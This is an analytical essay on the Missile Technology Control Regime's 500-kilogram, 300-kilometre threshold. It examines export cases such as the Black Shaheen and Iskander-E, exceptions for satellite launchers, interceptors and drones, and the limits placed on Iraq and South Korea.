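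In July 2002, Bolkcom and Squassoni's *Cruise Missile Proliferation* told Congress that the debate over the transfer to the UAE had lasted four years. It attributed such disagreements partly to how easily cruise missiles can trade payload for range. Two months later, the regime's members adopted the American approach to measuring range. According to Gormley and Speier, however, the regime weakened the new definition by also stating that the exporting government alone was responsible for determining range. The UAE received its missiles in 2003, after the members had agreed on the new definition. GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2004) found that members still disagreed about whether particular cruise missiles could be modified to fly farther.

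### Later sales to Saudi Arabia and Egypt

During the UAE's competition, Flight International reported that Saudi Arabia was discussing a version of Storm Shadow for its Tornado aircraft. The manufacturer was also offering Qatar another Apache variant, the Black Pearl.

The Saudi sale took about a decade longer, and Lewis pieced its history together largely from press reports. In October 2006 British officials told American officials that an upgrade of the Saudi Tornados would probably include missiles similar to the UAE's. In April 2007 a photographer saw a Saudi Tornado carrying a Storm Shadow in Britain. In February 2008 the leaders of two congressional committees asked the secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, to assure them that the administration would consult them before approving any such sale.

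Neither Britain nor Saudi Arabia announced a contract for Storm Shadow, but Arms Control Wonk's *Saudi Storm Shadow Sale Confirmed* (2012) found evidence of the sale in a leaked American diplomatic record. In October 2009, the commander of the Saudi air force told an American official that his country would acquire the missile from Britain. He was pressing the United States to sell Saudi Arabia the SLAM-ER, an American missile that he said had a shorter range. If Britain was willing to sell the more capable weapon, he saw no reason for the United States to withhold the SLAM-ER.

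It is unclear which version Saudi Arabia received, though Times Aerospace says it may have had a reduced range. NTI's *Saudi Arabia Missile Overview* says the manufacturer gives Storm Shadow's range only as more than 250 kilometres, while American intelligence puts it above 300. The manufacturer's figure doesn't settle which version was sold, since it would fit a missile with a range of either 290 or 550 kilometres.

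The British sale caused much less public argument than the French one. Lewis quotes Barrie as reporting an expectation that the Black Shaheen's configuration might become an acceptable baseline for exports and meet American concerns, even though Washington had tried to stop that missile and the members had since adopted a definition of range that counted against it.

France took up a similar order from Egypt. According to SLDinfo's *France and the Sale of Rafale to Egypt* (2021), Egypt requested SCALP missiles when it bought 24 Rafale fighters in 2015, and an official Egyptian video later appeared to show one in a hangar. The EurAsian Times, citing the defence publisher Janes, reports that France would have to cut the missile's range below 300 kilometres to comply with the MTCR. The UAE has also bought more Black Shaheens, its own version of the missile. Shephard Media's *Dassault captures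 mega Rafale order from UAE* reports that they were included in about €2 billion of missiles that came with its December 2021 order for 80 Rafales.

### Why do the figures cluster?

A stated range of 290 kilometres may be accurate. The designers may have needed no more range or had no room for more fuel, or the manufacturer may have weakened the export version, which Gormley and Speier call "dumbing down". Alternatively, the seller may be delivering the ordinary missile and understating its range in the brochure. The brochure looks the same in each case, so an official has to examine the missile or find out what related versions can do.

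The Iskander-E and the Black Shaheen both have domestic versions with much longer ranges, so a natural design limit probably doesn't explain the shorter ranges of the export versions. Army Technology also describes the Iskander-E as designed to meet the MTCR guidelines, so its 280-kilometre range is unlikely to be a coincidence. But this doesn't establish whether Russia changed the missile or only its description.

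Rosoboronexport lists the Iskander-E's weight as 3,800 kilograms, which allows a rough check of its range. By the method used earlier, a ballistic missile of that weight with a 480-kilogram payload and the Scud-B's proportions of propellant and structure would fly about 370 kilometres. With 500 kilograms it would fly about 360, which would put it in Category I. The comparison is loose because the Iskander uses solid fuel and was designed decades after the Scud-B, but a modern missile would normally be expected to do at least as well.

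Russia could have built the export version with less propellant and a heavier body. The missile also loses speed by manoeuvring while its engine burns and again near the target, so 280 kilometres may be its true range on an ordinary combat flight. The MTCR, however, defines range by the trajectory that takes a missile farthest. Knowing the propellant load would settle much of the question. CSIS gives launch weights of 3,800 to 4,020 kilograms for the Iskander family, and the lower figure matches the export missile, so weight alone is not evidence that Russia removed anything.

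Comparing the domestic and export versions is less helpful for BrahMos, because even the missiles for India's own forces were partly a Russian export. India depended on Russian technology, and Russia had belonged to the MTCR since 1995. GAO reports that other members questioned Russia's assistance and called for more discussion of what the missile could do. A range near 300 kilometres was also not unusual for an anti-ship missile. GAO counted more than 100 existing and planned types with ranges up to about 185 miles (298 kilometres) or more.

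The other evidence about BrahMos is mixed. When Pakistan tested a 700-kilometre cruise missile in August 2005, Indian newspapers called for BrahMos to match it. Gormley reports that they thought this would require restricted Russian technology, which suggests that the hardware did limit the range. But a Russian defence official, Colonel-General Anatoly Mazurkevich, said that a buyer could easily extend the range. He gave this as a reason for Moscow's reluctance to sell the missile to third countries, although Russia and India had expressed great interest in exporting it. His remark is notable because it went against Russia's commercial interest.

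India joined the MTCR in June 2016, and longer-range versions of BrahMos followed. Engineers may have added fuel or changed the engine, so the longer range alone does not show that the earlier stated range was false. But if a missile with the same tanks and engine flies much farther after a software change, the earlier hardware could already have flown well beyond its stated range. Comparing the launch weights and fuel loads of missiles built before and after 2016 would help show which happened.

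The PGM-4 is the clearest evidence that an exporter weakened the missile itself. A government rejected the design, the company shortened its range, and the government then approved it. For the Black Shaheen, reports of a smaller fuel load suggest that MBDA physically changed the missile, while the argument over altitude suggests that the sellers also chose a favourable way to measure its range. The last two explanations can therefore both be true of one missile.

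A long test flight can show that a stated limit was too low, but governments rarely see a buyer conduct one. Iran is one example, although its limit was unrelated to the MTCR. In 2017 its leader, Ali Khamenei, promised to keep Iranian missiles to a range of 2,000 kilometres. The Insider's *Going ballistic* reports that in March 2026 Iran launched two ballistic missiles towards Diego Garcia, 4,000 kilometres from its territory. This showed that Iran no longer kept to its declared limit, but outsiders could not tell, without knowing the payload or design, whether it had lightened an old missile or built a new one.

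### Evasion and restraint

If exporters ignored the MTCR, they would have little reason to advertise a range of 280 kilometres for a missile whose domestic version flies 400 to 500. The clustering of advertised ranges just below the threshold is therefore good evidence that the threshold affects what they offer. It is weaker evidence that buyers receive less capable missiles, because a seller can advertise a shorter range without changing the missile.

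The case that exporters evaded the threshold is strongest for the Black Shaheen. If the American calculation was right, the UAE obtained a missile that could far exceed the threshold, and the sellers classified it as below the threshold by measuring its range at sea level. The Saudi sale adds to the suspicion, since neither government explained which version was involved or how it calculated the range.

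Real reductions can also give less protection than they seem to. A missile that falls 10 kilometres short of the threshold is almost as useful to its owner as one that meets it, and the owner may be able to restore the missing range. The Ministry of Defence reportedly rejected GEC's first design for this reason. A reduction gives more protection if it takes more work to reverse, or if the buyer lacks the engineers to do that work. Lengthening a tank, as Iraq did with the Scud, is harder than refilling one.

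A range limit can have a large effect even when every seller builds right up to it. The effect should be measured against the range of the seller's own missiles, not by the distance between 280 and 300 kilometres. If Russia really does limit the Iskander-E to 280 kilometres, its customers get 120 to 220 kilometres less range than the Russian army has with the Iskander-M.

Some of the MTCR's effect also doesn't show up in lists of missiles sold. In 2006 India approached MBDA for complete cruise missiles and the technology to build them. The Indian press reported that the talks had failed at the last minute. Gormley thinks it more likely that the French government stopped the deal because of the MTCR. This is an inference, but it fits the regime's guidelines.

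Spector argues that the MTCR has helped keep most countries from acquiring powerful missiles. The great majority of states have neither Category I missiles nor weapons of mass destruction. He acknowledges that changes of government, better security and the end of the Soviet Union also contributed. His list of successes should be read with some caution, because it includes a Chinese decision in 1992 not to send M-11s to Pakistan, while Kan reports that China delivered 34 that November. Still, it is hard to explain why so few states have Category I missiles if suppliers treated the threshold only as a matter of wording.

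On this evidence, the threshold has restrained exporters most where a government examined the design before approving the sale, as Britain did with the PGM-4, and least where the exporting government accepted a convenient calculation, as France and Britain apparently did with the Black Shaheen. Britain was stricter with a missile from a British company than with one from a Franco-British venture with a contract at stake.

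The threshold still affects how easily manufacturers can export. In July 2026 the United States made a licence exception available for exports of unmanned aircraft to approved organisations in the UAE, so exporters can ship eligible aircraft without applying for an individual licence. According to Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE*, the exception covers only aircraft that cannot deliver 500 kilograms to 300 kilometres. This gives manufacturers another commercial reason to reduce the capability of designs slightly above those figures.

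## What does a capability test catch that nobody meant to ban?

A rocket that can put a useful satellite into orbit can also carry 500 kilograms far beyond 300 kilometres. Its maker cannot weaken it to get below the threshold, the way the makers of the Black Shaheen reportedly did, because the weaker rocket would be no use as a launcher. Some missile-defence interceptors and large drones also exceed both figures. All of these systems belong in Category I and so face the presumption of refusal, although few people think a surveillance drone is the kind of weapon the founders feared.

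### Satellite launchers

The founders included space launchers because their technology is, in Bowen's words, "virtually identical" to that of ballistic missiles. An exemption would have let a buyer import most of a missile programme by calling it a space programme. In his 2004 speech *Complementary or Competitive?*, Speier called identical controls on both "absolutely necessary" if seven governments were to apply one unambiguous rule.

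The United States needed about 18 months to persuade its partners to accept the controls. The partners would have to restrict civilian goods as well as munitions, and refusing civilian goods to developing countries would damage relations with those countries. As Bowen explains, the controls also threatened legitimate space projects between members and non-members.

In the mid-1990s, American intelligence analysts estimated that converting a space launcher into an intercontinental missile would be about as hard as developing such a missile independently. Congress's audit office objected that the analysts had presented assumptions of this kind as facts. Even if the analysts were right about intercontinental missiles, whose warheads return to Earth at several kilometres per second, converting a launcher into a missile with a range of only 300 kilometres should be easier, because its warhead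 returns much more slowly and heats up far less.

France accepted the rule on launchers but argued that the MTCR should not block exports to space projects that France considered peaceful. It was willing to let Brazil and India have rocket-engine technology, but the administration of George H. W. Bush persuaded it not to approve either transfer. Brazil had already used civilian rockets to develop two series of ballistic missiles, and it supplied weapons to Iran and Iraq. In India's case, the Americans could point to an earlier French engine, the Viking. According to the Wisconsin Project's *The Brazilian Bomb*, the French company SEP invited Indian engineers to help develop the Viking in the mid-1970s and later licensed India to build it. The group argues that this technology contributed to India's Agni missile, and it points to a commercial motive, since India hired the French-dominated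 Ariane group to launch its satellites.

The United States soon made an exception of its own. Brazil had sent seven rocket casings to America for heat treatment, which strengthens the metal. The Pentagon considered returning them a clear violation of American policy, but the State Department wanted to avoid weakening Brazil's president, Fernando Collor, who favoured non-proliferation. The United States returned the casings. The State Department then revoked the licensing agreements for further such work and assured the other members that American policy had not changed.

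The Pentagon responded by commissioning a study from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. RAND concluded that no safeguards could keep launcher technology out of missile programmes. It added that new launchers were a poor investment, and that a government unable to recover its costs might be tempted to sell the technology. Bowen reports that American officials used these arguments to persuade Taiwan and South Korea to suspend their launcher projects. But in CSIS's *MTCR Reform* (2025), a recorded discussion, the space specialist Kari Bingen says that the regime led South Korea, an American ally, to rely on Russia for space technology.

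In September 1993 the Clinton administration decided that a country could join the MTCR and keep its civilian rockets if it gave up its offensive missiles. The United States would also consider exporting launcher technology to members case by case, whereas it had previously presumed against such exports even to members. The change helped bring in Brazil, but it also meant that whether a launcher was acceptable now depended partly on who owned it.

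In January 2025 the Biden administration allowed case-by-case support for launchers in some countries outside the regime, but continued to refuse support for those countries' own Category I military missiles. Van Diepen argues in *Biden Administration Loosens Missile-Related Export Policy* that this undermines the Western case against launchers in Iran and North Korea, which rests on the claim that launchers and missiles are interchangeable. American officials can still cite their distrust of Iran, but that is a judgement about the recipient, and other governments may not share it. The White House issued a new space transportation policy on 20 August 2026. It includes a directive on space exports with a first deadline of 120 days, according to CSIS's *(Still) Awaiting Launch*.

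### Missile-defence interceptors

Many interceptors destroy a missile by hitting it, so they need great speed but carry only a small "kill vehicle" that steers into the target. Iraq extended the range of its Scuds by reducing their payload, and an interceptor's rocket can make the opposite trade, carrying a much heavier payload over a shorter distance.

The Chinese arms control specialist Li (2000), in *Ballistics Missile Defense and the Missile Technology Control Regime*, applied this reasoning to an early form of the SM-3, a ship-launched interceptor that the United States and Japan had agreed in August 1999 to research together. With its kill vehicle, the interceptor would reach 4.5 kilometres per second, enough to fly about 2,500 kilometres if fired at a target on the ground. Li then replaced the kill vehicle with a 500-kilogram payload, using a model supplied by the physicist David Wright.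 With that payload, the interceptor was moving at 1.42 kilometres per second, less than a third of its original speed, when its engine stopped at an altitude of 54 kilometres. Its calculated range was 261 kilometres.

This result puts the interceptor below the Category I threshold, but Li argued that errors in the model or a simple engine upgrade could put it above. At the same burnout altitude, a burnout speed about 9 per cent higher would be enough.

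The choice of formula may matter as much as the upgrade. Fetter's approximation, used earlier for the Scud-B, gives a range of about 310 kilometres for the same speed and altitude. Leaving out the ground covered during the burn reduces this to about 260 kilometres, so Li may have counted only the unpowered flight. A real interceptor climbs more steeply at first than the approximation assumes and would cover less ground during the burn, so the true range could be above or below 300 kilometres.

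In *Missile Nonproliferation and Missile Defense* (2007), Speier judged that the SM-3 slightly exceeded the threshold, Israel's Arrow exceeded it, and the large American interceptors based in Alaska and California far exceeded it. He placed most interceptors then in use or advanced development, including the American Patriot, below it.

An interceptor that can lift 500 kilograms may still be impractical as a nuclear missile. The Standard Missile, on which the SM-3 is based, is only 34 centimetres wide, while Li estimates that a 500-kilogram implosion bomb would be 58 to 76 centimetres wide. He thinks the wider warhead would make the missile less stable but would not prevent it from reaching its range, and that chemical and biological warheads could be shaped to fit. His evidence on stability is weak because he relies on the Al-Hussein, which had a lighter warhead than the original Scud and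 often broke up.

Some defensive missiles do pose a real risk of conversion, though. China, India, Iran, Iraq and Serbia all adapted the SA-2, a large Soviet anti-aircraft missile, to attack ground targets. According to Speier, an Israeli Arrow has simulated an attacking missile in a test, serving as the target for another Arrow.

Li also argued that the United States had to follow the MTCR rules it was pressing China to adopt as law. Those rules apply to Category I items regardless of purpose, so American officials could not excuse an interceptor as defensive if Chinese officials could not excuse a missile by its intended use. He rejected the reply that both partners belonged to the regime, because the guidelines make no exception for trade between members. His demand for consistency is fair, although his own calculation left it uncertain whether the interceptor was in Category I.

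Those who wanted an exemption thought the rule had become absurd. Kugler (2003), in *International Missile Defense Cooperation and the MTCR*, describes Israel's plan to send four Arrows to the United States for two tests, with two as spares. American officials warned that the United States could not return unused spares, because it would then be exporting Category I items to the country that had made them. They considered storing the missiles at sea, but eventually arranged for Israelis to remain in "possession" of the spares, so that Israel would be shipping them to itself.

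Kugler, who worked for Boeing's missile-defence division but spoke for himself, wanted Washington to declare all missile-defence cooperation outside the MTCR. He pointed out that the United States had supplied Britain with Trident, a nuclear-capable intercontinental missile, without destroying the regime. He thought allies would object if the United States insisted on controlling the interceptors that protected them.

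Speier wanted to keep the presumption of refusal because other members could respond to a general exemption for interceptors by making Category I exports of their own, and a buyer might divert the rockets or their technology. He proposed that the United States station large interceptors abroad under its own control, which the MTCR doesn't count as an export. A single site could defend almost all of Europe. His solution protects the regime better than Kugler's, but it only helps allies that are content not to own the interceptors.

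In December 2002, President George W. Bush directed officials to apply the MTCR in a way that would not impede missile defence cooperation with allies, but the restrictions lasted for years. In CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, the missile-defence specialist Tom Karako writes that a strict reading of the rules previously prevented Israel from selling the Arrow 3 abroad. Germany is now buying it, after years of opposition from the State Department.

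### Large drones

A drone with long endurance easily passes the range test. One that cruises at 300 kilometres per hour for 20 hours covers 6,000 kilometres, and the MTCR measures range one way. Such an aircraft stays out of Category I only if its payload is below the threshold, and large military drones such as the American Reaper and Global Hawk exceed it. But a drone cruising at 300 kilometres per hour takes an hour to travel the distance a Scud-B covers in about five minutes.

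According to Speier's account, reprinted by CSIS, the Pentagon working group that tentatively set the threshold in June 1983 considered payload, range (based on distances in Korea) and accuracy, but not speed. A slow drone therefore fell under the rule for missiles, even though it lacks the speed and surprise that American officials cited in 1987 to justify leaving out manned aircraft.

The United States first tried to change the rule by agreement, presenting a paper to the members in 2017 and a formal proposal in March 2018. Ford (2020) explains in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* that governments would have treated Category I drones with a maximum speed below 800 kilometres per hour as Category II. Cruise missiles would have stayed in Category I at any speed. The proposal therefore needed a definition of "cruise missile" and a way to measure maximum speed, for which it used an aircraft's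 never-exceed speed or maximum operating limit. These are limits for safe operation, so the new test would have depended partly on the kind of operating restriction that officials ignore when they calculate range.

American diplomats revised the proposal several times and discussed it at nine of the regime's meetings. Ford, then an assistant secretary of state, writes that many members supported it. He blames the lack of consensus on "foot-dragging by some" and hints at a hostile power among the members without naming it.

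On 24 July 2020 the Trump administration adopted much the same rule as national policy, so drones slower than 800 kilometres per hour no longer faced a strong presumption of refusal. The administration still reviewed each sale, required assurances about end use and refused to export factories for Category I drones.

Ford defends the decision as an application of the MTCR's guidelines. He argues that they set a presumption against export, which would be a prohibition if nobody could overcome it. He compares it with the presumption of innocence, which a prosecutor can overcome with evidence. The guidelines also leave each decision to the exporting government. He adds that strict controls had left the market for fairly harmless drones to suppliers outside the regime, especially China, that ask fewer questions about their customers.

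The text supports Ford on the first point, but his comparison supports his case less than he suggests. A court sets aside the presumption of innocence for one defendant after hearing evidence about that person, whereas the United States set aside the presumption of refusal for a whole class of aircraft before any buyer had applied. The guidelines allow Category I exports only on "rare occasions", and a standing rule for slow drones is hard to describe that way.

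His commercial argument is also disputed. Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, a research institute, says in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* (Kimball, 2020) that buyers increasingly want smaller drones, which the Category I restrictions never covered. If she is right, the new policy would win back few of the sales American companies had lost.

Critics were mainly concerned about the example the United States had set. Stohl said the decision "allows others to ignore international restraints". Another member that wants to sell a missile can likewise announce that its exception fits the guidelines. Van Diepen had warned in February 2018 that relaxing the rule for drones could later legitimise relaxing it for conventionally armed missiles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). Senator Bob Menendez objected separately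 that the policy would give deadly weapons to governments that abuse human rights.

President Biden kept the 2020 policy and issued a broader one on 3 January 2025, covering missiles and launchers as well as drones. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) said it would strengthen allies and the American defence industry while preserving non-proliferation. CSIS's *Missile Technology Control Regime Reform* quotes the policy's promise of "increased flexibility for case-by-case review" for certain partners with strong export controls. Van Diepen reads this as ending the traditional American ban on Category I exports to non-members. The ban on exporting production facilities remained.

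In less than five years, American policy had moved from loosening export controls on slow drones to loosening them on some missiles, broadly as Van Diepen had warned. The first step may not have caused the second, since Biden's officials had their own reasons, including military cooperation with Australia and Britain.

The second Trump administration dropped the speed limit for drones. On 15 September 2025 the State Department announced that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of manned fighters, a change approved by Secretary of State Marco Rubio. *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (Gordon, 2025) gives the F-16 as an example of such a fighter. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) cites a Reuters report that the change would open the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9 Reapers. An American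 official said the United States would become the leading supplier "instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China". Turkey is a member of the MTCR, so Ford's argument about suppliers outside the regime cannot explain Turkey's success.

In CSIS's discussion, Karako defends the change by saying that drones "are aircraft". But a cruise missile is also a small pilotless aircraft, and the MTCR lists both under unmanned aerial vehicles. Since MTCR members never adopted the American definition of a cruise missile, the change gives sellers a new reason to call a weapon a drone. Some observers fear that buyers could convert drones into cruise missiles. The Congressional Research Service notes that RAND reports from 2014 and 2018 played down this risk, and that it is unclear whether any country is trying to do this.

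In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security issued an interim rule, *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports*, that relaxed licensing for some commercial drones that can stay up for less than an hour. According to Steptoe's *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs*, the final rule, in force since 13 August, lets exporters send many drones with an endurance below three hours and a range below 300 kilometres to most destinations without a licence. Missile controls still apply to drones under the Commerce Department's authority that can fly farther, with extra restrictions on those able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres.

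China, which is outside the regime, has also revised its limits as civilian drones have improved. Chen (2026) reports in *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* that new rules announced on 19 October tighten controls on some riskier items and simplify exports of others now in wide civilian use.

### Why the argument moves to the exceptions

Nobody seriously disputes that a satellite launcher or a Reaper can carry 500 kilograms beyond 300 kilometres, whereas the United States and China argued about what the M-11 could do. Satellite launchers and Reapers clearly meet the capability test, but governments often don't want to act on that result. A broad test therefore leads them to argue less about the definition and more about exceptions based on who is buying, what the buyer wants and who will supervise the use.

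The MTCR's procedures encourage members to make their own exceptions, because any member can make one alone but all 35 must agree to narrow the definition. A government that thinks the rule is too broad will probably reinterpret it at home once negotiations fail, as the United States did in 2020. Its partners then can't be sure that every member applies the same presumption of denial to the same drone.

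A narrower definition would have had its own drawback. Argentina described the Condor II as a rocket for launching civilian satellites. Bowen reports that in July 1988 American intelligence revealed that the project ultimately aimed to provide Iraq and Egypt with 200 missiles each. If the founders had exempted launchers, European companies could have defended their sales to Argentina by pointing to the rocket's stated purpose. Under a broad test, the exporting government has to justify the exception and can attach conditions to the sale.

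This protection weakens as exceptions become routine, but how much is hard to measure. In January 2025, more than four years after the first American reinterpretation, Van Diepen still described imitation by other countries as a risk and named no government that had copied the American move. The Congressional Research Service called the new drone policy's effects on proliferation uncertain.

In the CSIS paper, Karako proposes going much further than any administration has, with a strong presumption of approval for close allies and strict controls kept for rivals. A bill in Congress would end the presumption of refusal for NATO members and some other partners. Deciding exports by recipient would avoid many of the absurd results that come from deciding them by the rocket's capability. But MTCR members have different allies, and Russia, which is also a member, could claim the same freedom to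 supply its own.

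## Have other missile limits handled the problem better?

The MTCR limits what its members sell, but governments have also limited what particular countries may build or test. In three cases they treated payload differently. The UN Security Council gave Iraq a range limit with no payload figure. The United States and South Korea agreed that South Korean missiles could carry heavier payloads over shorter ranges. For Iran, the Council referred to a missile's ability to carry nuclear weapons and gave no figures.

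| Limit | In force | Missiles restricted | Treatment of payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq: resolution 687 and its monitoring plan | 1991–2010 | Range above 150 km | Any payload counts |
| South Korea: guidelines as revised in 2012 | 2012–2017 | Range above 800 km, or too heavy a payload for the range | 500 kg at 800 km, more at shorter ranges |
| Iran: resolution 1929 | 2010–2016; disputed since September 2025 | "Capable of delivering nuclear weapons" | No figure |
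| Iran: resolution 2231 | 2016–2023 | "Designed to be capable of delivering nuclear weapons" | No figure |

### Iraq: a range without a payload

After the Gulf War, Security Council resolution 687 of April 1991 required Iraq to give up all ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, their major parts, and the facilities for repairing and producing them, as Butler (1999) summarises it in *Disarmament*. The resolution did not specify what warhead to assume when measuring the range. The Council filled this gap in the monitoring plan it approved that October, which covered any missile capable of exceeding 150 kilometres "regardless of payload". The plan's revised missile annex (United Nations, 1995) applies the same limit to cruise missiles, drones, sounding rockets and space launchers.

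Under this wording, neither method sellers used to get below the MTCR threshold would have helped Iraq. A missile that could carry 500 kilograms for 120 kilometres and 100 kilograms for 160 would have been illegal even if Iraq had declared the heavier payload. Declaring a light payload would not have helped either, because the limit did not depend on payload. This strictness made sense for biological weapons in particular. UNMOVIC's *An improved missile verification system* (2007) notes that an effective biological payload can be as small as 20 litres.

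Between 1991 and 1993, Iraq secretly worked on a missile called the G-1, using parts from the SA-2 anti-aircraft missile. Iraq later declared that the G-1 stayed within the 150-kilometre limit with a 450-kilogram warhead and a reduced fuel load. UNMOVIC (2003) reported that Iraq admitted it had never installed the smaller fuel tanks intended to limit the range. The inspectors concluded that even with those tanks, the missile could have exceeded the limit with a lighter warhead.

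### The Al-Samoud 2

Iraq developed the Al-Samoud 2, a liquid-fuelled missile that used the SA-2's engine, while UN inspectors were out of the country between December 1998 and November 2002. According to UNMOVIC's working document, Iraq conducted 23 flight tests. The missile exceeded the 150-kilometre limit in 13 of them, and its longest flight was 183 kilometres. A US government news report, *Iraqi Missiles Reported to Exceed U.N. Limits*, also counts 13 flights over the limit, but out of 40. That total comes from what Hans Blix, UNMOVIC's chairman, reportedly told diplomats in January 2003. It may include tests of another version, so the commission's own document is the better source.

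Blix told the Security Council on 27 January 2003 that Iraqi officials had told him the missile's final range would be below 150 kilometres (*An Update on Inspection*). Iraq later protested that, with full warheads and guidance systems, the missiles would not fly as far as they had in tests. "They have a point," the missile specialist Aaron Karp told a reporter, in an article archived by Global Policy Forum. He expected that Iraq had a heavy version and a light one.

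Iraq's argument was physically sound, because a modest amount of extra weight could lower a small missile's burnout speed by about a tenth, enough to cut a 183-kilometre flight to 150. But the weight of the warhead was irrelevant under the monitoring plan, since Iraq could always fit a lighter one. Iraq had a better argument about the guidance system. A missile is of little use without one, so a test without it could overstate the range of a working weapon. Iraq's claim that it was still developing the missile was weaker, because it had delivered about 63 to its armed forces by February 2003.

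The test flights therefore did not quite settle the matter. UNMOVIC's *Examples of lessons learned in the course of the work* (2005) explains that measuring range is easy for a missile like the Scud-B or the Al-Hussein, which exceeded the limit by a wide margin. For a missile whose range is close to the limit, conditions on the day of a flight can affect the result, so experts have to use their judgement.

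UNMOVIC convened a panel in New York on 10 and 11 February, with specialists from China, France, Germany, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and the United States; the Russian nominee could not attend. Experts from four countries had each run a separate computer simulation using the data that Iraq had declared. *Text of Chief U.N. Inspector's Letter* (Blix, 2003) reports that the panel was unanimous, but does not give the payloads the experts assumed or the ranges they calculated. UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003) says the panel concluded that all variants of the missile were "inherently capable" of more than 150 kilometres.

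Because the panel used Iraq's own data, its finding was hard for Iraq to dispute, but it could judge only missiles that Iraq had described adequately. The Al-Fatah, a solid-fuelled missile, had flown 161 kilometres in a test, although Iraq gave its range as 144. *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003* (Blix, 2003) explains that the experts needed Iraq to clarify its data before they could assess this missile. They never reached a verdict, because the inspectors left Iraq the following month. Removing payload from the rule had simplified the legal question, but the inspectors still needed technical information to answer it.

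### Rules that inspectors could check with a ruler

The Al-Samoud 2 also broke a much simpler rule. In 1994 UNMOVIC's predecessor, UNSCOM, had told Iraq to keep the diameter of its liquid-fuelled missiles below 600 millimetres, and the Al-Samoud 2 had a diameter of 760 millimetres.

Iraq may well have had an innocent reason for widening the missile's body. NTI reports that Iraqi technicians had wanted to widen an earlier design from 500 to 750 millimetres to make it more stable in flight, and an Iraqi engineer gave inspectors the same reason for the Al-Samoud 2. The wider body also increased propellant capacity, since a tank 760 millimetres wide holds about 2.3 times as much per metre of length as one 500 millimetres wide.

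A wide missile body also leaves room for more engine power. UNMOVIC's *The development of Iraq's missile capabilities* (2003) notes that the Al-Samoud 2's body could have held two SA-2 engines side by side. The inspectors found no evidence that Iraq was attempting this, but the idea was practical. According to the Washington Institute, India powered its 250-kilometre Prithvi missile with a pair of SA-2 engines.

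A limit on diameter is easier to verify than a limit on range. An inspector can measure a missile's diameter in a workshop before the missile has flown. To calculate its range, the inspector must know the payload, the fuel load and how long the engine will burn, and a developer can change all three after a test. UNMOVIC therefore concluded that range alone was "an insufficient criterion" for judging a missile still under development.

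UNSCOM added other rules of this kind. It prohibited Iraq from converting SA-2s to attack ground targets and from testing SA-2 engines that it had modified to burn for longer. In November 1997 it also banned the use of these engines in ballistic missiles. The monitoring plan prohibited solid-propellant vacuum mixers with a capacity above 210 litres. Iraq therefore had to mix the propellant for each Al-Fatah motor in five batches and struggled to make good motors this way, largely because its raw materials varied in quality.

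Such rules can ban harmless designs. A missile with a range of 100 kilometres would have been illegal if its body was 700 millimetres wide. Iraq never formally accepted the diameter and engine restrictions, but UNMOVIC reports that it produced no missiles that violated them while inspectors were in the country before December 1998.

The inspectors' presence probably mattered more than the wording of the limit. The limit was the same in 1995 as in 2001, but Iraq developed the Al-Samoud 2 only after the inspectors had left. While in Iraq, they observed engine and flight tests, installed cameras, searched documents and tagged missile parts. Iraq was also under sanctions and the threat of force, so the MTCR's members could not simply copy this arrangement for their customers.

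### Destroying the missiles

On 21 February 2003, Blix ordered Iraq to begin destroying the Al-Samoud 2 by 1 March. The order covered the missiles and their warheads, as well as the engines, guidance equipment, production machinery, software and design documents that Iraq could have used to build more. Iraq could keep the basic launch vehicles, but UNMOVIC would tag them and monitor their use.

Iraqi officials first tried to persuade Blix that the missile was legal but later accepted its destruction, he said in a briefing reproduced by Al-Bab. By 17 March, Iraq had destroyed 72 missiles and 47 warheads under UN supervision, according to a joint UNMOVIC and IAEA (2003) statement. The inspectors left the next day, shortly before the American-led invasion. Arms Control Today's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* (2003) cites a later UN report that 25 missiles and 326 engines remained.

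Some specialists thought the order was disproportionate. Victor Mizin, a Russian former inspector, told the same reporter as Karp that the violation "isn't particularly worrisome", according to a copy of the article kept by CASI, a group that campaigned against the sanctions. He saw the order mainly as a way for Blix to assert UN control while Washington was threatening war. Mizin may have been right about the danger, since the longest test flight exceeded the limit by only 33 kilometres. But the Council had set no margin for small violations, and if Blix had tolerated a range of 183 kilometres, Iraq could have treated that as the new limit.

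### South Korea: more weight for less distance

In 1979, a year after testing its first ballistic missile, South Korea agreed with its ally, the United States, to limit its missiles to a range of 180 kilometres and a payload of 500 kilograms in return for American missile technology. In 2001 the two governments raised the range limit to 300 kilometres, and South Korea joined the MTCR.

The original limit caused suspicion even between allies. American press reports in 1999 described a South Korean test in which a missile flew only about 40 kilometres. American officials suspected that it had carried little fuel and could have flown more than 180 kilometres with full tanks. The distance flown was weak evidence of the missile's maximum range, as in North Korea's Nodong test.

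On 7 October 2012, South Korea announced a new missile limit of 800 kilometres with a 500-kilogram payload. It could also put heavier warheads on shorter-range missiles. Press accounts gave the permitted payload as one tonne at about 500 kilometres and two tonnes at 300. South Korea and the United States wrote the payload-range trade-off into the rule, whereas the MTCR's members only promise to take account of it.

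A schedule of this kind can follow the performance of a single missile, so that a missile which complies with one warhead also complies with the others. The South Korean schedule apparently didn't. Suppose a solid-fuelled missile has an exhaust speed of 2.45 kilometres per second and an empty mass equal to 15 per cent of its propellant. Using the Scud-B's losses and burnout altitude, and allowing for the curve of the Earth, gives these rough ranges for two sizes of the missile:

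| Payload (kg) | Permitted range in 2012 (km) | Missile sized for 500 kg at 800 km | Missile sized for 2,000 kg at 300 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 800 | 800 | 1,040 |
| 1,000 | About 500 | 420 | 630 |
| 2,000 | 300 | 180 | 300 |

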